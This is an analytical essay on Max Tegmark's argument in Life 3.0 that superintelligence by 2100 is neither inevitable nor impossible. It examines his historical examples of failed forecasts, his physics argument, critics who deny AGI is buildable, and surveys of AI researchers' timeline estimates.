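# Max Tegmark on whether superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable or impossible

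## What Tegmark claims about superintelligence and the year 2100

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who moved from cosmology into machine learning. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In August 2017 he published *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a book for general readers about what could happen if machines become more intelligent than people. In a short passage in chapter 1, under the heading "Timeline Myths", Tegmark argues that it is wrong to be certain either that superintelligence will arrive this century or that it won't. At the end of the chapter, he lists both beliefs as a single misconception, "Superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable/impossible."

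Nearly the same text appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which predates the book.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Both texts draw on "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 for AI researchers, economists, legal scholars and ethicists. Tegmark recalls in chapter 1 that the organizers chose the least alarmist title they could think of, because mainstream AI researchers had often dismissed talk of AI risk as scaremongering. The organizers kept the press out, and the ground rules in the Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) barred anyone from sharing a participant's statements without permission. The organizing committee included three founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig,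 who wrote the standard AI textbook. The participants spent one full morning on the question "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", with talks by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. That afternoon they debated whether an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until it is superintelligent, was science or fiction.

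The conference participants agreed on much of what to work on. An open letter, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed, proposed that the field aim for beneficial intelligence instead of intelligence of any kind, and listed research topics. The participants disagreed about when anyone would need the results. A poll at the conference gave a median around the middle of the century, but some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark defends more or less the same position in the passage on timelines, that people can agree on what to work on without agreeing on dates.

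### What he means by superintelligence, and who disagrees

Tegmark blames many disputes about AI on people using one word for two things, so chapter 1 has a table of definitions. Intelligence is the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans", and he treats "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as other names for it. Superintelligence is "general intelligence far beyond human level". He doesn't claim that these definitions are better than other people's. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from his own Future of Life Institute, defines AGI slightly differently, as a system that would outperform humans at *nearly every* cognitive task. That definition allows some exceptions but requires the system to do better than humans on the remaining tasks, not just as well.

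Tegmark switches between these terms in his passage on timelines. He asks how long it will take for machines to go far beyond human-level AGI, which is a question about superintelligence. He words the two myths in terms of "superhuman AGI", a phrase that isn't in his table but evidently means the same thing. Then he cites surveys about *human-level* AGI, an earlier milestone. In chapter 4 he separates the two, saying that people would first have to build human-level AGI and then use it to create superintelligence. He thinks the second step is hard to dismiss once the first has happened, because an AGI could design better AGI. Doubt about when human-level AGI will arrive also applies to superintelligence built this way, so the surveys are evidence against "inevitable". They are evidence against "impossible" only if one also accepts that superintelligence could follow before 2100.

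In chapter 1, Tegmark sorts people in the debate by when, if ever, they expect AGI and whether they think it will be good for humanity. Digital utopians are almost certain that it will turn out well, and most of them think human-level AGI might come within twenty to a hundred years. Tegmark's main example is Larry Page of Google, who argued to Elon Musk late one night in July 2015 that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Techno-skeptics think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it won't happen for hundreds of years, so they consider it silly to worry now. Andrew Ng, who had recently been chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared such concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The beneficial-AI movement, to which Tegmark and Russell belong, regards human-level AGI this century as a real possibility and thinks a good outcome will require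 safety research. Tegmark's diagram also includes "Luddites", who are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI, but he leaves them out of the schools of thought that he says "need to be taken seriously".

The myths don't match these camps exactly. Nobody Tegmark describes explicitly says that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable. Even the digital utopians, in his closing summary, consider superhuman AGI only *likely* this century. The techno-skeptics come closer to the "impossible" myth. They put the date centuries away, and one of them, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, told Tegmark he was 100% sure it wouldn't happen in Tegmark's lifetime.

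### The argument in steps

Tegmark doesn't number his argument, but it runs like this:

1. The question is how long it will take machines to go far beyond human-level AGI. The common mistake is to think that we know the answer "with great certainty".
2. People have over-promised technology before. Fusion power plants and flying cars have not arrived, and the founders of AI expected far too much from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. So we should distrust anyone who claims to know that superhuman AGI will come this century.
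3. People have also been wrong in denying that a technology would come, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford was about nuclear energy and the astronomer Richard Woolley about space travel. So we cannot say with great confidence that the probability for this century is zero.
4. The most extreme denial holds that superhuman AGI is physically impossible. But a brain is itself matter that computes, and no law of physics prevents us from building a more intelligent arrangement of matter.
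5. Surveys have asked AI researchers when they think the chance of human-level AGI will reach at least 50%, and the leading experts disagree.
6. Therefore "we simply don't know".
7. Many safety problems may take decades to solve. As long as we aren't completely sure that superhuman AGI won't come this century, we should start safety research now.

Tegmark uses over-hyped technologies against the claim that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable, and failed denials against the claim that it is impossible. Both track records are reasons to distrust confident forecasters on any subject, but neither shows how hard superintelligence is to build. The physics argument addresses the claim of impossibility itself rather than the reliability of the people making it. Against inevitability, Tegmark cites only the history of hype and the disagreement among experts in this passage, not any specific obstacle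 that might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2100.

Uncertainty about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2100 justifies starting safety research now only if that research is slow and the stakes are high enough to warrant the effort. Tegmark says in the passage that the research is slow, and the rest of the book is largely about the stakes.

The one-line version is also looser than the argument behind it. "Inevitable" can mean that nobody could stop superintelligence from coming, but the passage is only about what anyone *knows*. Someone could reasonably deny inevitability because governments or companies could decide not to build superintelligence, but Tegmark doesn't give that reason here. Likewise, the physics in step 4 is a reply to the claim that superintelligence is strictly impossible, while the failed denials in step 3 are a reply only to the claim to be sure that it is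 impossible.

Figure 1.5 of the book pairs each myth with a fact. A reader's online notes, titled *Max Tegmark*, paraphrase the fact about superintelligence by saying that it may come in decades, in centuries or never, and that AI experts disagree. That fits chapter 3, where Tegmark writes that most experts' estimates range from decades to centuries and that some guess never.

### Not certain, not impossible, and how likely

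It is easy to read this argument as a claim that the chances are about even, or that nobody can say anything useful about them. Tegmark claims neither. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence exists by 2100. The "inevitable" myth amounts to *p* = 1 and the "impossible" myth to *p* = 0. To reject both is to say

0 < *p* < 1,

which rules out the two endpoints and nothing in between. (In practice Tegmark is also rejecting values so near the endpoints that people treat them as certainty.) Someone who puts *p* at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% can both accept the passage. They disagree about how likely superintelligence is, which is a third claim, and the passage gives no number for it.

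The book can also describe superhuman AGI as likely without contradicting Tegmark's claim that superintelligence by 2100 is neither certain nor impossible. In the summary at the end of chapter 1, he writes that the beneficial-AI movement, his own camp, "views it as likely this century", which implies a probability above one half but short of certainty. This is one camp's belief, and Tegmark lists timing among the legitimate controversies, on which well-informed people differ. He thinks everyone in that controversy should accept from the start that the outcome is neither certain nor impossible.

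This combination of views predates the Puerto Rico conference. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarized a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, to arrive sometime this century, but thought it very difficult to predict when. It is consistent to be fairly confident about a hundred-year window and quite unsure about the decade, and "we simply don't know" describes that position badly unless one specifies what we don't know.

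In chapter 3, Tegmark uses a different argument to reach the same two modest conclusions about human-level AGI, with no deadline attached. He asks whether computers are powerful enough. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain are typically about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which cost about $300 million. But simulating a brain may not be the cheapest way to get human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Tegmark elsewhere counts among the digital utopians, estimated that a conventional computer needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS to match the image processing in a human retina, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much computation as a retina. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS, which a $1,000 computer could reach in 2015.

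Tegmark takes this to show that a shortage of hardware is no longer a strong argument against AGI. He doesn't treat it as the answer, since nobody knows how much computation human intelligence requires. The software also remains unknown, and he compares researchers to climbers who can see only the nearest mountain and can't tell how many more lie behind it. He concludes that there is "absolutely no guarantee" that we will build human-level AGI in our lifetime, or ever, but also "no watertight argument that we won't". The climbing comparison partly fills a gap in the chapter 1 passage by giving a reason why arrival might be late that comes from the nature of the problem rather than from other people's failed forecasts.

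He has sometimes put it more strongly. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind*, which dates from 2018 or later because it mentions "the late Stephen Hawking", quotes him calling AGI "pretty inevitable" unless humans wipe themselves out first by other means. He adds that building AGI is probably easier than understanding the brain, just as building airplanes was easier than working out how birds fly. This doesn't commit him to the myth that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable, since he is talking about AGI, not superintelligence, and names no date. It is harder to reconcile with the "or ever" of chapter 3. The quotation is too short to show whether he had grown more confident since writing the book or was speaking loosely to a magazine.

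### The book and the web page

The argument predates *Life 3.0* by a year. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) credits Tegmark with creating the myths page, "a new feature on the site", as part of his talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. The institute's online library, *Our content*, dates the page to 7 August 2016. The schedule of EA Global (2016) lists Tegmark that same day in Berkeley for a session on the "Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI", with Dario Amodei, Toby Ord and others.

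The whole myths text also appears in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which the library dates to 14 November 2015. The text may not be that old, because the page has clearly been expanded since then. Its reading list includes *Life 3.0* and talks from a 2017 conference. The library's dates can also be too late, as with *Life 3.0*, which it dates to 22 November 2021, four years after the book came out. Most likely, the Institute put up the general page in 2015, Tegmark wrote the myths for his talk in August 2016, and someone later copied them into the older page. The myths page also lists *Life 3.0*, so it has been edited too, and its present wording may not be exactly what visitors saw in 2016.

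Tegmark then reused the text for chapter 1. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the book and promised a survey of experts' forecasts and a broad spectrum of views. That survey starts with the passage on timelines. The two versions share their structure, their examples and most of their sentences. Both even include a first-person remark about sympathizing with Rodney Brooks, which is odd on an institutional web page. The book changes the web page's "superhuman AI" to "superhuman AGI", in keeping with its table of definitions. It also changes what Woolley dismisses from "interplanetary travel" to "space travel".

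The only difference that affects the evidence is the median answer in the Puerto Rico poll, which is 2045 on the web page and 2055 in the book. Tegmark doesn't explain the discrepancy in either version. The conclusion that experts disagree holds with either figure. In both versions, he also says that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away. He was writing in 2016, so this describes opinion before the advances of the following decade.

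## Failed predictions and the laws of physics

Most of Tegmark's examples are famous wrong predictions that people tend to quote without the words that made them less foolish. The full quotations still support much of what he concludes, though not always for the reason he gives.

### Dartmouth, fusion and flying cars

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955 to get money from the Rockefeller Foundation. They wanted ten men to spend two months of the next summer finding out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these. Tegmark calls this an overly optimistic forecast. They were too optimistic about what one summer's work could achieve, but the proposal doesn't predict human-level AI by any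 date.

In quoting the proposal on the Future of Life Institute page, Tegmark replaces a sentence with an ellipsis, probably to save space. That sentence bases the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The founders were presenting their boldest idea as a guess, and it is close to Tegmark's own argument a few lines later that physics doesn't forbid machines more intelligent than brains.

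He could have found better examples of hype. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their sources. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

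Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he also finds that people commonly exaggerate it. Writers often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. A 1970 article in Life magazine had Minsky promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal, and the reporter, who also called Alan Turing "Ronald", was not a careful one. (Minsky later recalled having expected it to take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of his saying so before 1981.)

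Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level computing systems within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the research group AI Impacts judges that they weren't much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. After about 1973, according to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s focused mostly on programs for narrow commercial tasks. The over-hyping Tegmark has in mind did happen, but it came largely from a few prominent people over less than twenty years.

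Tegmark doesn't say who promised fusion plants and flying cars. One example for fusion is the physicist Homi Bhabha, who predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades when he presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. No fusion power plant existed when Tegmark wrote, six decades later. Flying cars are an odder example, because engineers did build them. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, flew in 1949 and received its American airworthiness certificate in 1956, but hardly anyone bought one. Superintelligence wouldn't need buyers to count as having arrived, since one working system would be enough.

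Another problem with using past hype to argue against superintelligence by 2100 is that the technology could arrive decades later than forecast and still meet that deadline. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. If it takes five times as long, it will arrive in 2059. He also thought it "odds on" that someone would manage it within a hundred years, and that forecast still has decades to run. The record of hype is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to doubt someone who says only "this century". It does still show how easily able people become overconfident.

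### What Rutherford said, and what Szilard knew

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and reporters recorded his words differently. The blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011) reproduces the account in The Times, in which Rutherford calls splitting atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and says that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. Nature reported the phrase as "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had disposed of the hope altogether. Another version limits the remark to the means and knowledge of the time, while A. S. Eve's 1939 biography has Rutherford saying that commercially useful atomic energy is "not likely ever" to come. Tegmark quotes only the word "moonshine",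 which is consistent with all of these versions.

The differences matter because Rutherford was discussing a particular method, which the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* identifies as breaking nuclei with accelerated protons. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and very few protons in a beam hit a nucleus. The hits release energy, but far less than the beam uses. Rutherford was right about that, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that his remark is true of a single reaction. It is not true of a *chain* reaction. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter a nucleus easily. If the nucleus then splits and releases two neutrons, each can split another nucleus, giving 2, 4, 8 and so on. After eighty doublings the number is about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

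The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford was wrong even about this. In a Physics in Perspective article whose conclusion Backreaction quotes, he argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes Rutherford's fear that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace, but he could have feared this and still thought it unlikely. A physicist who knew Szilard told Web of Stories that he heard Rutherford insist for over twenty minutes that nuclear energy would never be released. Rutherford could have said this because he believed it or to hide what he knew. If Jenkin is right, Tegmark's best-known failed prediction was not Rutherford's honest forecast, though it would have misled anyone who relied on it just as badly.

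Tegmark writes that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's talk. The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard gave two accounts of when he had the idea. In one, it came to him on 12 September, as soon as he read The Times. In the other, he brooded for weeks and had it in early October. Jardine prefers the second, partly because Szilard had a heavy cold at the time of the lecture, but she admits this is surmise.

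It is also generous to call Szilard's idea an "invention". He reasoned that if some element gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one, a large enough mass of it will sustain a chain reaction, but he didn't know whether such an element existed. He first suspected beryllium because he relied on a published value for the mass of helium that turned out to be wrong. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Much of the patent relied on hypothetical particles, such as neutrons bound together in pairs, and the device it described would not have worked.

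By 1938 Szilard was testing indium, and that failed too. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he then abandoned the idea, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That month in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and reinstated the patent. Even then Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's talk.

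The longer story supports Tegmark's argument better than the 24-hour version. Szilard, the most persistent believer in chain reactions, gave up on them weeks before he learned that they might work after all. Neither he nor the expert who denied the possibility could tell how close a working chain reaction was. But success also depended on a natural property of uranium that beryllium and indium lacked, and Szilard couldn't have changed that, however clever he was.

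Stuart Russell made the comparison with AI before Tegmark, in a 2014 essay called "Of Myths and Moonshine", which the Future of Life Institute page lists among its references. Russell replied to Rodney Brooks that the gap between an authority's denial and the breakthrough can sometimes be only hours. That is true at most of the idea, since a working reactor took nine years and a wartime effort to build.

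Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that general intelligence depends on abduction, the leap from a puzzling observation to a plausible explanation, and that nobody has a theory of how to program it. More data and computing power won't help, in his view, because the machine learning of the time did only induction, generalizing from examples. If he is right, AI is in a worse position than nuclear physics was in 1933, when Szilard knew exactly what he was looking for and only had to find an element that fitted. But Larson's argument works only if abduction can't emerge from training on examples, and the lack of a theory doesn't show that it can't. Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them. Larson was also writing about systems far weaker than today's.

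### Woolley and the price of the Moon

Richard Woolley arrived at London Airport from Sydney in the first days of 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, and told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, wanted to give him a medal for it. Tegmark quotes only part of what Woolley said. According to Nigel Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley also doubted that "anybody will ever put up enough money" and said we would learn more by spending the same sum on telescopes. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Mike Dworetsky of University College London reports that Woolley was complaining about all the *writing* on space travel, and that he then estimated that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Dworetsky thinks Woolley's only failure was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much on prestige.

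That is too kind to Woolley, who had also made a technical denial. Twenty years earlier, in a Nature review of a book on rockets, he called the whole procedure "essentially impracticable" because of its fundamental difficulties. The book's author had asked readers to remember that people once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. Woolley wrongly dismissed this argument, which Tegmark now uses him to illustrate.

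By 1957 his critics were using the quotation again. In The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957), a reviewer from the British Interplanetary Society compared him with Simon Newcomb, a greater astronomer who had declared flying machines contrary to the laws of physics just before the Wright brothers flew. Sputnik was launched four months after the review. Events have contradicted one of Tegmark's two versions of the quotation more clearly than the other. His book has "space travel", which has plainly happened. His web page has "interplanetary travel", which matches the report in The Spectator that week, and so far only machines have travelled to other planets.

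### What the failed denials can show

The argument that defeated Woolley doesn't always work. In *Space Travel Troubles*, Neil deGrasse Tyson (1998) describes enthusiasts who reason that because people invented flight when nobody thought it possible, and reached the Moon sixty-five years later, it must be time to visit the stars. Tyson replies that sending people to the stars is neither inevitable nor coming soon, and so far he is right. Woolley's critics also start from the premise that experts once denied flight, so that premise alone can't distinguish the good argument from the bad one.

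With nothing else to go on, the chance that an eminent expert's denial will fail is about the share of comparable past denials by such experts that failed. If that share is 1 in 20, an expert's denial of superintelligence by 2100 still leaves a 5% chance of it. Tegmark's anecdotes don't establish the share, because he gives two failures without the total number of denials. Two failures would be half of four denials, 5% of forty, or 0.1% of two thousand.

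People rarely collect denials that come true, because they make dull stories. In the first version of *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) confidently predicted that no machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person within ten years, and by late 2025 none could. Anyone who doubted the hype in Tegmark's own examples, such as Bhabha's fusion plants or Good's forecast for 1978, was also right. Together, Tegmark's two lists don't show whether confident promises or confident denials fail more often.

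It would be hard to do much better. Holden Karnofsky looked widely for a systematic record of how well futurists have done, and his main finding, reported on his blog Cold Takes, was that this is difficult to judge. Anyone trying would also have to decide which denials are comparable, because Rutherford was talking about a method, Woolley in 1956 largely about money, and Brooks about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

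Still, Tegmark needs only one of these cases to be a real failure. Someone who puts the probability at zero *because* a great expert says so assumes that great experts are never wrong when they say something won't happen, and one counterexample refutes that. Woolley's 1936 review is enough, whatever Rutherford meant. The anecdotes don't weaken the position of a skeptic who puts the probability at 1% and gives reasons.

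### What physics permits

Tegmark argues that the laws of physics allow matter to be as intelligent as a person, because the human brain is made of matter. He adds that nothing in those laws makes the brain the best possible arrangement of matter, so they also allow something more intelligent.

The first half is close to a proof, provided one accepts that the brain thinks by physical means. It holds even if the physicist Roger Penrose is right that the brain relies on processes no computer can carry out. Digital computers would then be insufficient, but one could still in principle build a machine that uses those processes. The second half is a reasonable extrapolation. The brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, with signals that travel millions of times more slowly than light, and a machine need not have any of these limits. In chapter 2 of the book, Tegmark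 cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the most computing a lump of matter could do, which is about 10<sup>33</sup> times more than the technology of the day could manage. Computing power isn't the same as intelligence, but physics evidently leaves a lot of room for machines to surpass the brain.

Three claims about superintelligence are easy to confuse. It is *physically possible* if no law of nature forbids it. It is *feasible* if people could make it with knowledge and resources they could obtain. It is *buildable by 2100* if they could do so in the time left. Each claim is stronger than the one before. Nuclear reactors were physically possible long before people existed, and a natural one ran in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. They became feasible for us only after the discovery of fission, and the first artificial one ran in 1942 rather than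 much later because of the war.

Tegmark's argument establishes the first claim, which few serious skeptics deny, but leaves the other two open. The better arguments against AGI concern the second claim, and his point about quarks doesn't answer them.

### Two arguments that nobody can build it

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. They deny that anyone can produce it on a machine by learning from data, and they offer a mathematical proof, which runs roughly as follows:

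1. Give an imaginary engineer every advantage. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of how humans behave in them, and she can use any learning method.
2. Set her an easy target. She must find a program, below some fixed length, whose behavior in such situations is human-like noticeably more often than chance would make it.
3. Suppose she had a method that always did this efficiently. She could then use it to tell data that a short program reproduces perfectly from data on which no short program beats guessing.
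4. That second problem is known to be intractable, on the standard assumption that the problems computer scientists call NP-hard have no efficient solution. The resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could cope.
5. So she has no such method, and neither do real engineers, who work under worse conditions.

They conclude that human-level AI is not imminent, let alone inevitable, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys". Tegmark lacks a specific obstacle to cite against people who are sure that AGI is coming, and this result gives him one. If the proof is sound, it also undermines his own view that AGI is a real possibility this century, at least for AGI built with machine learning.

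The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works efficiently for *every* pattern of situations and behaviors, including patterns built to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behavior is one particular pattern and may have structure that makes it much easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that this pattern is among the hard ones, and accounting for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which learn some patterns far more easily than others.

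Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Software routinely solves industrial scheduling and chip-design problems that belong to NP-hard families, because the cases that come up in practice aren't the hardest ones. Recognizing handwritten digits also requires learning a pattern from examples, and machines have done it well since the 1990s, so the hardness of learning in general can't settle whether a particular pattern is hard to learn. The proof's conclusion could still be true, since human behavior might turn out to be one of the hard patterns. Even then, the proof is about reproducing *human* behavior, which Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't require, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like one.

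Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use a different argument to reach an even stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system, whose behavior no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce. Since computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence. The weak step is the assumption that a machine must model the human system to match what it does. Tegmark's comparison with birds and airplanes suggests that a machine could work in some other way. Landgrebe and Smith answer that human conversation is also the product of complex systems, so a machine can't master it by any method. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and long conversations with machines have since become common.

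## What the surveys of AI researchers show

Tegmark gives figures for only one survey, the poll at the Puerto Rico conference, and it is the hardest one to check. The web page gives the median guess as 2045, while Tegmark's book gives it as 2055. The Future of Life Institute also reports that most AI researchers at the conference guessed before 2060, which is consistent with both figures. In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark repeats the 2055 figure and says the median fell to 2047 at a follow-up conference two years later. If the web page is right, the median rose by two years instead.

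The book's figure is probably the better one, since Tegmark repeats it and bases a comparison on it. But no original report of either poll seems to be public. The Future of Life Institute's account of the 2015 conference covers the talks, panels and guests but doesn't mention a poll, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists twelve surveys without including it. So outsiders can't tell how many people answered, exactly what the organizers asked, or who counted as an AI researcher.

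The drop to 2047 may only mean that different people answered the survey. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters because an average can move when nobody has changed their mind. Two of them, the AI timelines researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Whatever the poll's true median was, other surveys have also found a wide spread of opinion, using methods that anyone can inspect.

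### Four surveys compared

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013 of four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh polled 849 people, both experts in AI or robotics and non-experts. AI Impacts summarizes his results in *Walsh 2017 survey*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked a much larger group most of the 2016 questions.

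All four surveys were about "high-level machine intelligence", but the term didn't always mean the same thing.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 |
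| The same survey | A subset | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2036 | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI experts only | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| The same survey | A subset | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2037 | 2116 |

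The surveys use different kinds of average. Müller, Bostrom and Walsh report medians, so half of the people who named a year named an earlier one. Grace and her colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which needn't be the median of the individual dates. For 2016, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also gives medians of 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance.

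"Most professions" is also easier to reach than "every task", so Müller and Bostrom's early dates don't show that their respondents were more optimistic. Neither milestone is quite Tegmark's AGI, which must do any *cognitive* task at least as well as humans, regardless of cost. A machine could meet his definition without being able to wire a house. Other things equal, his AGI should arrive before machines that do every task better and more cheaply.

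The averages hide large differences among researchers. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Researchers don't seem to notice how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about timing, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". The averages can also change quickly. The forecast date for machines to be able to do every task changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years closer in the fourteen months during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

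### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

The strangest result is that the 50% date for occupations was later than the one for tasks, by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

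Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The questions also came in a different order. People in the occupations group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last automated.

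The order of the questions seems the most likely cause. In the plain medians for 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of automating that last job within 100 years and *all* jobs within 90, while the group that considered only "every task" gave the same chance within 40. Respondents who had just pictured the hardest job seem to have kept it in mind when they answered, while the others seem not to have thought of it. Even the job of AI researcher alone got 50 years, 10 years more than the estimate for all tasks, which include AI research.

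A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. In 2016 the first group's median was 40 years, but the second group's median chance within 40 years was 30%, not 50%. In 2023 answers to the two versions of the question about tasks put the 50% point 17 and 34 years away.

These effects support "we simply don't know" better than disagreement does, since some experts might still know the answer when others disagree with them. If similar groups of experts give very different answers to nearly the same question, probably few of them had a settled view before they were asked. In 2023, the researchers' answers implied that human-level AI was more likely than not this century when the question was about tasks, but slightly less likely than not when it was about occupations.

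### The chance by 2100

Survey respondents' dates for a 90% chance are more useful for estimating the chance by 2100 than their dates for a 50% chance. Two people can both name 2050 as their 50% year while one puts the chance by 2100 at 95% and the other at 60%, because the second takes seriously the possibility that it never happens. Among Walsh's AI experts, the median date for a 90% chance was 2109, so they probably put the chance by 2100 a little below 90%. Among Müller and Bostrom's respondents it was 2075, but that median leaves out the 28 people, about one in six, who answered "never" for a 90% chance.

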